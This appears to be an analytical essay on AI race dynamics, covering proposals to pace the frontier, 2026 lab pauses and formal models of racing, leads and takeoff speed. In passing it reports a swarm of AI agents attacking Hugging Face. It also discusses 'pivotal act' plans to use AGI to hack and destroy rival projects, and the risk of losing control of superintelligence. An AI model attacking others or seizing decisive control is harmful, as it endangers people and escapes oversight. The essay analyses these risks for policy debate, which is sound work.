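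None of this lets a lab choose for everyone. Even if all labs should slow down, that gives one lab a reason to slow down alone only if doing so makes the others likely enough to follow. Suppose that slowing together is worth 10 to a lab, that slowing alone is worth −5, and that nobody will slow if it does not. The lab should then slow only if the chance that the others follow is above one third. The replaceability objection amounts to the claim that this chance is close to zero, which needs evidence about rivals.

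Arguments against pausing often mix reasons that depend on what others do with reasons that do not. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on others building AI if one actor stops, and a pause that China also observed would answer it. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would still oppose it, he should rest his case on AI's benefits and the claim that it can be built safely.

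Rules can also bind a single country, a level between one lab and the whole world. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers within a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's larger proposal puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but this paper suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better. A US law would stop one American lab from taking the place of another that slows down, but it would not bind Chinese developers, who are six to twelve months behind by Amodei's estimate.

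### How plans act before deeds

An actor's intentions can change the regime before it has built anything, because its rivals act on what they expect it to do. A developer has to order chips, build data centres and hire staff long before it needs them, so it cannot wait for a rival to succeed before responding. It forms its expectations from speeches, budgets and the accounts of people who have changed jobs.

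In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this reasoning to a plan he had heard from dozens of people worried about human extinction. Under the plan, a careful team would build the first safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. His examples of force were hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending drones to wreck their hardware, and threatening them until they stopped. People who discuss AI risk call such a step a *pivotal act*, which originally meant an action that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later.

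The argument for the plan is that AGI could cause extinction if nobody aligns it very carefully, and that if the first team to build AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. The team should therefore use its AGI to stop them. Critch agrees about the danger and that somebody has to deal with the other projects, but he denies that the team has to do it alone. Before it reaches AGI, the team will probably develop other capabilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible or harmless. It can demonstrate these to the outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

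He also thinks that the intention alone does damage. Other companies will hear of it, for instance from departing staff. They will then see the contest as winner-take-all, so they will hurry and take more risks. They may also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Inside the team, suspicion of outsiders can turn into suspicion of colleagues. Once the team has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before a competitor shuts the team down. These effects would shorten the lead and reduce the care that the plan depends on.

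Critch favours developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency to stop a runaway AI, so long as the companies that build AGI are not the ones planning to use them. He later proposed spreading this work over many institutions and states, which could make the world safer piece by piece. One example was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI.

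His critics found the example vague. Someone would have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part, so it would still involve coercion, only less visibly. They also argued that an action unlikely to cause a disaster can still be likely to precede one. For example, extra procedures make a careful project less likely to do harm itself but can let a careless project overtake it. If AGI would destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless somebody stopped its spread, some decisive action would be necessary even if planning it frightened everyone else.

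Part of this dispute is about how complex systems become safe. One participant compared AI to a nuclear power plant, whose safety comes from many layers of protection and hardly ever from a single heroic intervention. The reply was that AGI would be too new for general lessons about complex systems to settle anything. The participants also disagreed about how bad the outcome would be by default. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain will accept more hostility from rivals in return for a way to prevent that disaster.

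Decisive action could be necessary even if planning it provokes a race. In that case, a supporter of a pivotal act has to show either that the act is still worth attempting after rivals have sped up, or that the team can keep its aim secret through years of hiring and resignations. Critch's prediction about fear and racing is plausible but has not been clearly tested, since he did not think any successful AI company held the pivotal-act philosophy.

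### Does talk of a race create one?

Governments can provoke the same fear when they talk about winning at AI, even if they mean only market share. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, so a state could win in a lasting sense only by permanently disabling or subjugating its rival. A country that thought its rival was close to being able to do this might prefer to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

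Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the danger of race rhetoric in 2018, and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to it in 2025. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The White House later titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson also quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

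They describe how such talk could become self-fulfilling. A government that believes its rival is racing spends more on AI to protect itself. The rival cannot tell whether the spending is defensive, so it treats it as a threat and spends more too, which gives the first government new evidence that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which each side's attempts to protect itself leave both less secure. This closely resembles the case of the racing country that correctly concludes at every annual review that it should keep racing.

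Arbel and Tokson's evidence, however, mostly covers half of the loop. They show that American officials use the race as a reason for lighter regulation. To show that talk of a race has been self-fulfilling, they would also need evidence that Chinese leaders sped up because of it, but they say only that this may happen.

Many officials hold that the rivalry is real whether or not anyone calls it a race. The AI Action Plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. If they are right about the stakes, both governments would have strong reasons to compete even without that label. OpenAI takes a similar view. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by its chief executive,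 Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

Arbel and Tokson concede much of this. They think an American lead is worth having, and that without the race framing, normal competition would continue and development would not stall. They claim that the framing adds to the pressure and gives labs an excuse to neglect safety. The disagreement is then about how much of the present speed comes from the framing and how much from interests that would exist anyway. One way to find out is to watch what happens when the framing changes and the interests stay the same.

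### What followed the calls for pacing in 2026

The talk did change in 2026, at least among American AI companies. In late July more than a thousand of their employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter reached 1,171 signatures, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories.

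The signatories asked for the ability to slow down together, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Fortune (2026) explained that this would require tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. That is reasonable to want if labs are racing partly because each expects the others to. In another comment published with the letter, Stephanie Chan named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

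In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without waiting for anyone else. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and supported access for independent evaluators.

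The US government's response was mixed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation largely stalled. But Amodei could cite a White House accord with provisions similar to his plan for evaluators, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

By the start of December, some conduct had also changed. Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had committed to do the same. thezvi welcomed this but found that neither company was giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both were protecting intellectual property. Amodei values evaluators because, although they do not slow anything themselves, they would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Limiting their access weakens that check.

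Some measures slowed development directly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees were following them. The company was also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

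The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases are weak evidence that the labs ignored the calls for restraint, because developers had probably done much of the training before Amodei's essay appeared. If the labs had slowed training in the autumn, the effect would show up mainly in the models of 2027.

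It is also hard to tell how much effect the statements had. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had good reason to react to the same events, and might have paused training even if Amodei had published nothing. The commitment to evaluators is a more likely example of one company influencing another, because it was a specific promise that Anthropic made first and OpenAI then matched.

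Whether an announcement moves rivals depends on how they interpret it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, saw Amodei's legislative proposals as a way for established labs to write the rules and keep newcomers out. A competitor who agreed with him would have little reason to slow down. A delay is harder to dismiss than an essay because the lab gives up time against its rivals. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are only months apart, but Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day he announced the delay.

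Amodei does not expect setting an example to be enough. His November essay calls for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining, but Stanton expects the White House to be unreceptive to any bill.

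## Does racing widen the leader's lead or shrink it?

Racing speeds up the leader, but it can also speed up the follower, and the length of the lead depends on both speeds. This complicates the usual reason developers give for refusing to slow down, which is that they would lose their lead.

Suppose a leader is six points ahead on some capability scale and both developers gain one point a month, so the lead is six months. The leader then races and gains 1.5 points a month for a year. If the follower keeps its old pace, the gap grows to twelve points and the lead to twelve months. If the follower also speeds up to 1.5 points a month, the gap stays at six points, but the lead shrinks to four months because the follower can now cover those points faster.

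Racing for a year lengthens the lead only if the follower matches less than two thirds of the leader's acceleration. For three months of racing, the limit is one third. The follower's higher speed shortens the lead at once, while the leader's extra points build up month by month, so a leader has to race for some time before racing lengthens its lead.

### What racing does to the follower

Racing can shrink a lead by making rivals try harder. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a US project to dominate the world through AI would have to remain the best option after rivals reacted to it. His example is the Soviet Union, which built its own nuclear arsenal after the United States showed what the weapons could do. In his reading of the evidence in early 2025, China's leaders wanted specific applications of AI and a strong position in the technology, not world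 domination. If so, an American project might start the race it was meant to respond to. This effect is largest when the rival has room to speed up. A country that already builds as fast as its chip supply allows cannot respond much.

A follower may also give up, which widens the lead. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied this kind of discouragement in 1987 in a model of research races between firms that watch each other's progress. Suppose a follower has to spend 20 to stay in a contest for a prize of 100, so it stays only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If the leader's sprint cuts that chance from 30 to 15 percent, the follower drops out. If the two were nearly level and the sprint cuts the chance from 50 to 40 percent, the follower stays and may even spend more to recover.

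Discouragement therefore matters most when the follower is far behind, research is expensive and second place is worth little. AI fits these conditions only loosely, because the second-best model still earns money and a government that fears for its survival may stay in the race almost regardless of what it must give up.

Spillovers limit how far racing can widen the gap. Suppose the follower gains one point a month from its own work and also closes 5 percent of the gap each month by copying. A leader that starts six points ahead and gains 1.5 points a month pulls away until the gap levels off at ten points, where copying gains the follower half a point a month and offsets the leader's faster progress. But racing can make copying easier, for instance if the leader releases products sooner or guards its secrets less carefully. If the follower then closes 10 percent of the gap each month, the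 gap levels off at five points, which is less than the leader's initial lead.

Theft is the extreme case of a shrinking lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a determined state could steal a model's trained parameters and close much of the gap at little cost. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Stricter security would help, but intense surveillance may put off the best researchers, and a project concentrated in a few secure places is easier to destroy in one attack.

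Revenue helps the leader because a company with the best product can earn more, buy more chips and train a better model. But selling the product also shows competitors what works, as happened with OpenAI's o1. Reinvestment therefore widens the lead only if the leader can turn its income into new capabilities faster than followers can copy what it already has.

So far, leads have stayed short, rarely more than a year by Amodei's estimates. Because the leaders have spent heavily for years, this suggests that followers' efforts and copying have offset much of what the leaders gained. Racing may still have lengthened some leads, since a slower leader might have lost its lead altogether.

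### When a lead feeds itself

Leads could become harder to close once AI does a large share of economic work. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two economies, one of which starts ahead, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it.

The central mechanism needs only two of these gaps. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. Leaving out the initial head start, and with enough hardware for everyone, they change as follows:

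x′ = −ax + cz

z′ = −bz + dx

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps fade as the follower copies and catches up. The number c measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, through data and experience, and d measures how much better AI increases its use. If the gap in use has settled, z equals (d/b)x. The gap in quality then grows at the rate cd/b − a, so the lead feeds itself when

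cd > ab.

Even a small lead will grow if the product of the two feedbacks (cd) is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps fade (ab). In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both gaps fade at 0.20 a year, so ab is 0.04. Both feedbacks are 0.9, so cd is 0.81 and the gaps widen. In another case, the gaps fade at 0.25 a year and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1. There cd is 0.005, which is below the ab of 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

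The mechanism still operates when hardware is scarce, but it works differently. At first the shortage holds the leader back, because it cannot use more AI than its data centres can run. But if the leader spends its higher income on hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage comes to hold back only the follower. A lead can also grow because better AI directly speeds up AI research. In the equations this makes *a* negative, and the gap in quality then widens even if the leader learns nothing from wider use.

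Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the two economies tended back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 percent of these extreme cases had AI that sped up its own improvement. The length of the head start mainly affected how extreme the divergence became, and barely changed how often the economies converged. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

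Sytsma drew each uncertain number evenly from a wide range, so these shares reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He also assumed that AI can fully replace human labour and that developers can deploy it reliably, with no accidents or loss of control.

The way Sytsma's model treats the follower matters even more for the effect of racing. Gaps fade at constant rates in the model, so a follower never tries harder because it has fallen further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, runaway leads would be less common, and gaps that would otherwise grow forever would end up very large but finite. The model therefore shows how an existing lead could grow, but it leaves out the response most likely to stop that growth.

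He also simulated attempts to restrain the leader after its income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest package, which restricted both the leader's research and its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12 percent of the cases with self-improving AI and 93 percent of the cases without it. A follower that expects self-improving AI to make the lead self-reinforcing has reason to act before the gap opens, and so may add effort that the model omits.

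### Racing and pacing between two firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the follower's response directly and adds the risk of disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which this happens, so a hazard of 0.05 a year means about a 5 percent chance of disaster in a year. In the general model, the hazard can rise as the frontier moves further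 above the threshold.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β, and development costs nothing.

A simple case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race forever, their profits grow at the rate α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the expected value of later profits at the rate r + λ. For each unit of initial profit, racing is worth

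R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both pace along the threshold, their profits grow only at g(α − β), but there is no risk. Pacing is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

P is at least as large as R when its denominator is no larger, that is, when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.05 a year.

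Below that level, an agreement to pace cannot hold. A firm that races is always at the frontier, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same risk as under joint racing and earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm does better by breaking the agreement.

Racing is a best reply to racing as long as the hazard λ is no greater than a second cutoff, (1 − g)α. A firm at the threshold with a small lead over a rival that always races can avoid the hazard by pacing for a moment, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profit by the same amount either way, so β does not affect the choice.

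When α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs give three regions. An equilibrium here means that neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy, from any position the two might reach.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. Inside it, both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will keep racing. The worked example of the racing country involved the same self-consistent but inferior choice, except that here the rival's behaviour follows from its own interests.

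Nobody can infer AI companies' payoffs from the fact that they are racing, either. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies bring in theirs. We can't tell from their haste whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Similarly, two AI companies at full speed could be in the region where only racing can be sustained or in the one where both would do better by pacing.

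### What happens to the lead, and to the chance of pacing later

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing doesn't widen the gap if the follower races too, because both move at the same maximum speed. The pacing strategy closes the gap: the follower races until it catches up, while the leader waits or moves along the safety threshold, and both pace only after that. The leader gives up its lead in return for its rival also stopping at the threshold.

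That exchange fails if the rival keeps racing. In one example, the leader is at the threshold and slightly ahead, and the hazard lies in the middle region. The leader could pace until the rival catches up and then race again. Against a rival that always races, this is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The leader loses its lead and gains only a short safe interval. Slowing down benefits the leader only if it changes what happens after the rival catches up.

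Firms can also race too far to return to pacing. If the frontier is above the threshold, pausing means waiting for safety to catch up, with no growth and some continuing risk. Suppose the numbers above hold, with a hazard of 0.08 and a discount rate of 0.15, and one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed. Two level firms will then pause if they are up to about 1.1 units above the threshold, where the wait is 2.3 years. If they are further above it, they do better to race forever. Firms that start at the threshold and race together pass this point after 2.3 years, so by racing they remove the conditions under which they would have agreed to pace.

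Hidden progress makes pacing even harder. Suppose a firm deploys new capabilities L years after developing them, and they become visible and start to affect profits and risk only then. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for L years before its rival notices. By then it has opened a gap of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close even if it races from then on. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but less as the lag grows.

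With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.06 a year, joint pacing can last only if the lag is at most about one year. With a hazard of 0.08, the limit rises to about 3.1 years because a secret race is more dangerous for the firm that starts it. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. On this account, the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted both check a promise after the fact and shorten the head start a firm would gain by breaking it.

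Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. But the model treats the speed of safety work, g, as fixed, so it shows which strategies sustain themselves at a given g and leaves out strategies that change g. If racing pulled researchers away from safety and cut g from 0.5 to 0.4, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.05 to 0.06. At a hazard of 0.055, only racing could then last, where before either strategy could. If pacing freed researchers for safety work and raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, and at a hazard of 0.13 only pacing could last. In both cases, the strategy that changed g would be more self-supporting than the model suggests.

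The model also leaves out copying and the cost of research, so its follower never learns from the leader and never gives up. Copying would probably make a leader less keen to race, since it could keep less of its gains, while the chance of driving a rival out would make it keener.

### Do the reasons for racing also defeat it?

Governments may want more than profits from a lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for a US race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They say this case assumes that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it, and that states are rational, well-informed and concerned above all with survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and claim that these make racing extremely dangerous.

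If rivals understand that an American ASI would leave them defenceless, they have reason to stop it. If espionage works, they can steal the research and keep pace. Otherwise, they may attack the data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. So a leader that protects its lead from spillovers increases the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely at the scale required. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

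They add two dangers that would remain even if the United States avoided war. The first is losing control of ASI. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very quickly at about the level of ASI, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such speed would leave little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would be catastrophic. The second danger is that, if ASI can be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which threatens the democracy the race was meant to protect.

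This argument counts more against racing for total superiority than against racing for a smaller advantage. One reader of the paper suggested that policymakers may only want cheap labour and a far larger economy, which need not threaten a rival's existence. Mateusz questions what a lead short of total superiority would achieve. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. If a race ended with the United States ahead but China still able to do it great harm, both could be worse off than before, as in the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

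Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only if it expected the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

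A state needs little confidence in its rival here because racing alone is assumed to be worth only 2. One critic objected that commercial incentives at home could outweigh the shared interest in restraint. If racing alone were worth 8, a state would need to be more than one third confident in its rival. If it were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Another reader pointed out that restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while racing alone is best for a state as a strategic actor.

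Critics also doubted that states could verify restraint. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would look different from civilian AI, but companies may approach ASI through a series of ordinary products. A government might also hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Both problems are examples of the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which matters most when each side is tempted to cheat.

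Katzke and Futerman themselves give a case in which a state would race. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of an ASI it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build one. But the 20 percent is another estimate that may depend on what the United States does. If American restraint, backed by verification, lowered that estimate below 10 percent, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

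### How the size of the lead changes the game

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of an AI race. Its teams can trade safety for speed, and they are most tempted to do so when they are close together. Having more teams makes disaster more likely, and knowing more about rivals' progress can too. Each team decides once and doesn't adjust as its rivals progress, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

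*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, builds on this model. It replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and allows a catastrophe to be worse for a state than losing to its rival. A state that pauses takes full precautions but can still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, in which case both states suffer a loss of C, where winning safely is worth 1.

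The chance that the leader wins if both do the same is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance. From these assumptions, Roussel and colleagues derive four "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
- In *Trust*, both mutual racing and mutual pausing are stable.
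- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

Under their formulas, a longer lead can make agreement harder or easier, depending on C. When σ is 0.1, the loser gets nothing and the states are level, they are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust up to about 8.9 and in Safe Harmony above that. If the leader then pulls ahead until its chance of winning is 88 percent, it has less to fear from pausing, but the follower has more to gain by racing against a rival that pauses, so Trust disappears. With C at 2, the states move from Trust to Subversion, and the longer lead destroys a possible agreement. With C at 5, they move from Trust to a mutual pause as the only stable outcome, which makes agreement easier.

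A leader that races so that it can pause later therefore needs to know how its rival rates the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite public statements, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that concern is growing, but these show a trend in opinion, not the value that either government places on C. They also model the contest as happening only once. They expect that in a contest played over time, a state would stop pausing when further safety work gained it less than getting ahead of its rival.

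### Can a follower help by pausing first?

A follower with little hope of winning might do better to stop racing. Stopping lengthens the lead, and the leader spends the extra time on safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely for both.

The next table illustrates the argument with Roussel and colleagues' formulas. It keeps the leader's 88 percent chance and sets C at 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Each cell lists the leader's expected value first.

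| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| Leader races | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.60, −0.05 |

If both choose at the same time, the follower races because racing is better for it whatever the leader does. The leader therefore races too, and the follower gets a payoff of −0.05. If the follower can commit to a pause before the leader chooses, the leader pauses too and the follower gets 0.12. But once the leader has paused, the follower could get 0.26 by starting again. The leader must be able to see the pause, and it needs either some assurance that the pause will last or enough of a lead to respond in time if it doesn't.

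The argument also depends on other assumptions. The follower must prefer its rival's victory to a catastrophe, which may not be true of bitter enemies. Second place must be worth little, since a follower that can still profit from its own weaker AI has a reason to continue. And the leader must be willing to use the time for safety instead of just enjoying a longer lead.

While leads are as short as Amodei estimates, the followers with the most influence on the leader also have a real chance of overtaking it. If the leader raced further ahead, their chances could become small enough for the argument for pausing from behind to apply, but until then racing would increase the danger that the pause is meant to reduce. One blogger who had argued for pausing from behind had largely abandoned the idea by May 2026. He no longer trusted takeoff to be smooth enough for the plan to work, and he doubted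 that a short pause would be nearly enough to solve alignment.

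## Do racing and pausing make takeoff faster or slower?

Developers who race buy more chips and set more AI systems to work on AI research, and both could shorten takeoff. However, OpenAI once argued that takeoff would be slower if developers moved early, because less spare hardware would be available when AI began to automate research. A pause delays takeoff, but the hardware that piles up in the meantime may make it more abrupt once development resumes.

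### Why more computing power would shorten takeoff

Once AI systems do most AI research, the supply of chips limits how many of them can work at once. Suppose one AI researcher needs 100 chips. A developer with a million chips can run 10,000 researchers, and one with ten million can run 100,000. The larger workforce won't make discoveries ten times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for results. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make takeoff about five times as fast, as Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

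A simple growth model shows what this estimate implies. Let C be computing power and S the efficiency of AI software, so that C × S measures how much work the AI researchers can do. Leaving out constants, the proportional growth rate of software is

g = (C × S)^λ / S^β.

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If computing power, C, stays fixed during takeoff, the time needed for a given software improvement is proportional to 1/C^λ. If ten times the computing power makes progress five times faster, λ is about 0.7.

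Without extra chips, takeoff accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each tenfold improvement in software makes further progress about 1.6 times as fast. If β is instead 0.9, each tenfold improvement slows further progress by about a third. More chips shorten takeoff in both cases.

METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a paper in which nine economists study simple models of how AI may speed up AI research, and warns that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses. In the model above, the term could mean only that λ is positive, so AI helps with research, or that λ is greater than β, so progress keeps accelerating. Evidence that AI tools help researchers supports only the weaker claim.

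Most of the informal evidence is of that weaker kind. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools. Their threats suggest that AI makes engineers more productive, but they don't show how much it speeds up research as a whole. In the essay's judgment, AI only began to accelerate its own development in 2026, and the two leading companies had pulled ahead earlier for ordinary commercial reasons.

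Sceptics expect the feedback to weaken as developers rely on it more. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential, because loss and repetition increase as developers add more agents and computing power to a problem. In the model, λ would then fall as C rises. A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that training is a bottleneck, because current models acquire deep new skills through long rounds of training that don't get shorter when the models think faster. If a fifth of research time goes on such learning, research can become at most five times as fast, even if all the other work takes no time.

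### OpenAI's case for starting early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that takeoff would probably be slower if AGI came sooner, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest possibility. He thought an earlier start would probably also make coordination easier, and that a slow takeoff would give developers time to work out safety by experiment and give society time to adapt.

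In the earlier example, the overhang is the number of AI researchers that a developer can run on the day it learns how to build one. If the developer learns how while chips are scarce, it starts takeoff with 10,000 AI researchers, but if it learns five years later, it might start with 100,000.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists several ways in which the supply of computing power could later jump, including new chip technology, a sudden rise in investment and the end of a moratorium on training. It also states that its argument assumes time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because during takeoff researchers can study the systems that actually pose the danger. But if the years before takeoff would bring much better safety methods or institutions, a later and faster takeoff could still be safer.

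Whether racing reduces the overhang depends on what developers race to do. If they improve their methods and use existing chips, AI starts automating research while chips are scarce. If they mainly pay for more chips, a larger stock will be available when the methods arrive. Developers do both, so Altman's argument can't show in general that racing slows takeoff.

The record since 2022 supports part of his argument. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how developers have been using up this spare capacity. Demand now exceeds supply, and rental prices for four-year-old chips have started to rise. The essay reports the conventional view that by 2030, AI will take up most of the world's advanced chipmaking, and computing capacity will no longer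 be able to grow at its present rate. A takeoff that began then would have few other factories to draw on.

By racing, developers have used up much of their room for further growth, but they have also filled data centres with chips that nobody would otherwise have made. Any takeoff will therefore start from a far larger stock. According to the essay, AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. By the AI Futures Project's ratio, the same methods would produce a takeoff 125 times as fast on the larger stock.

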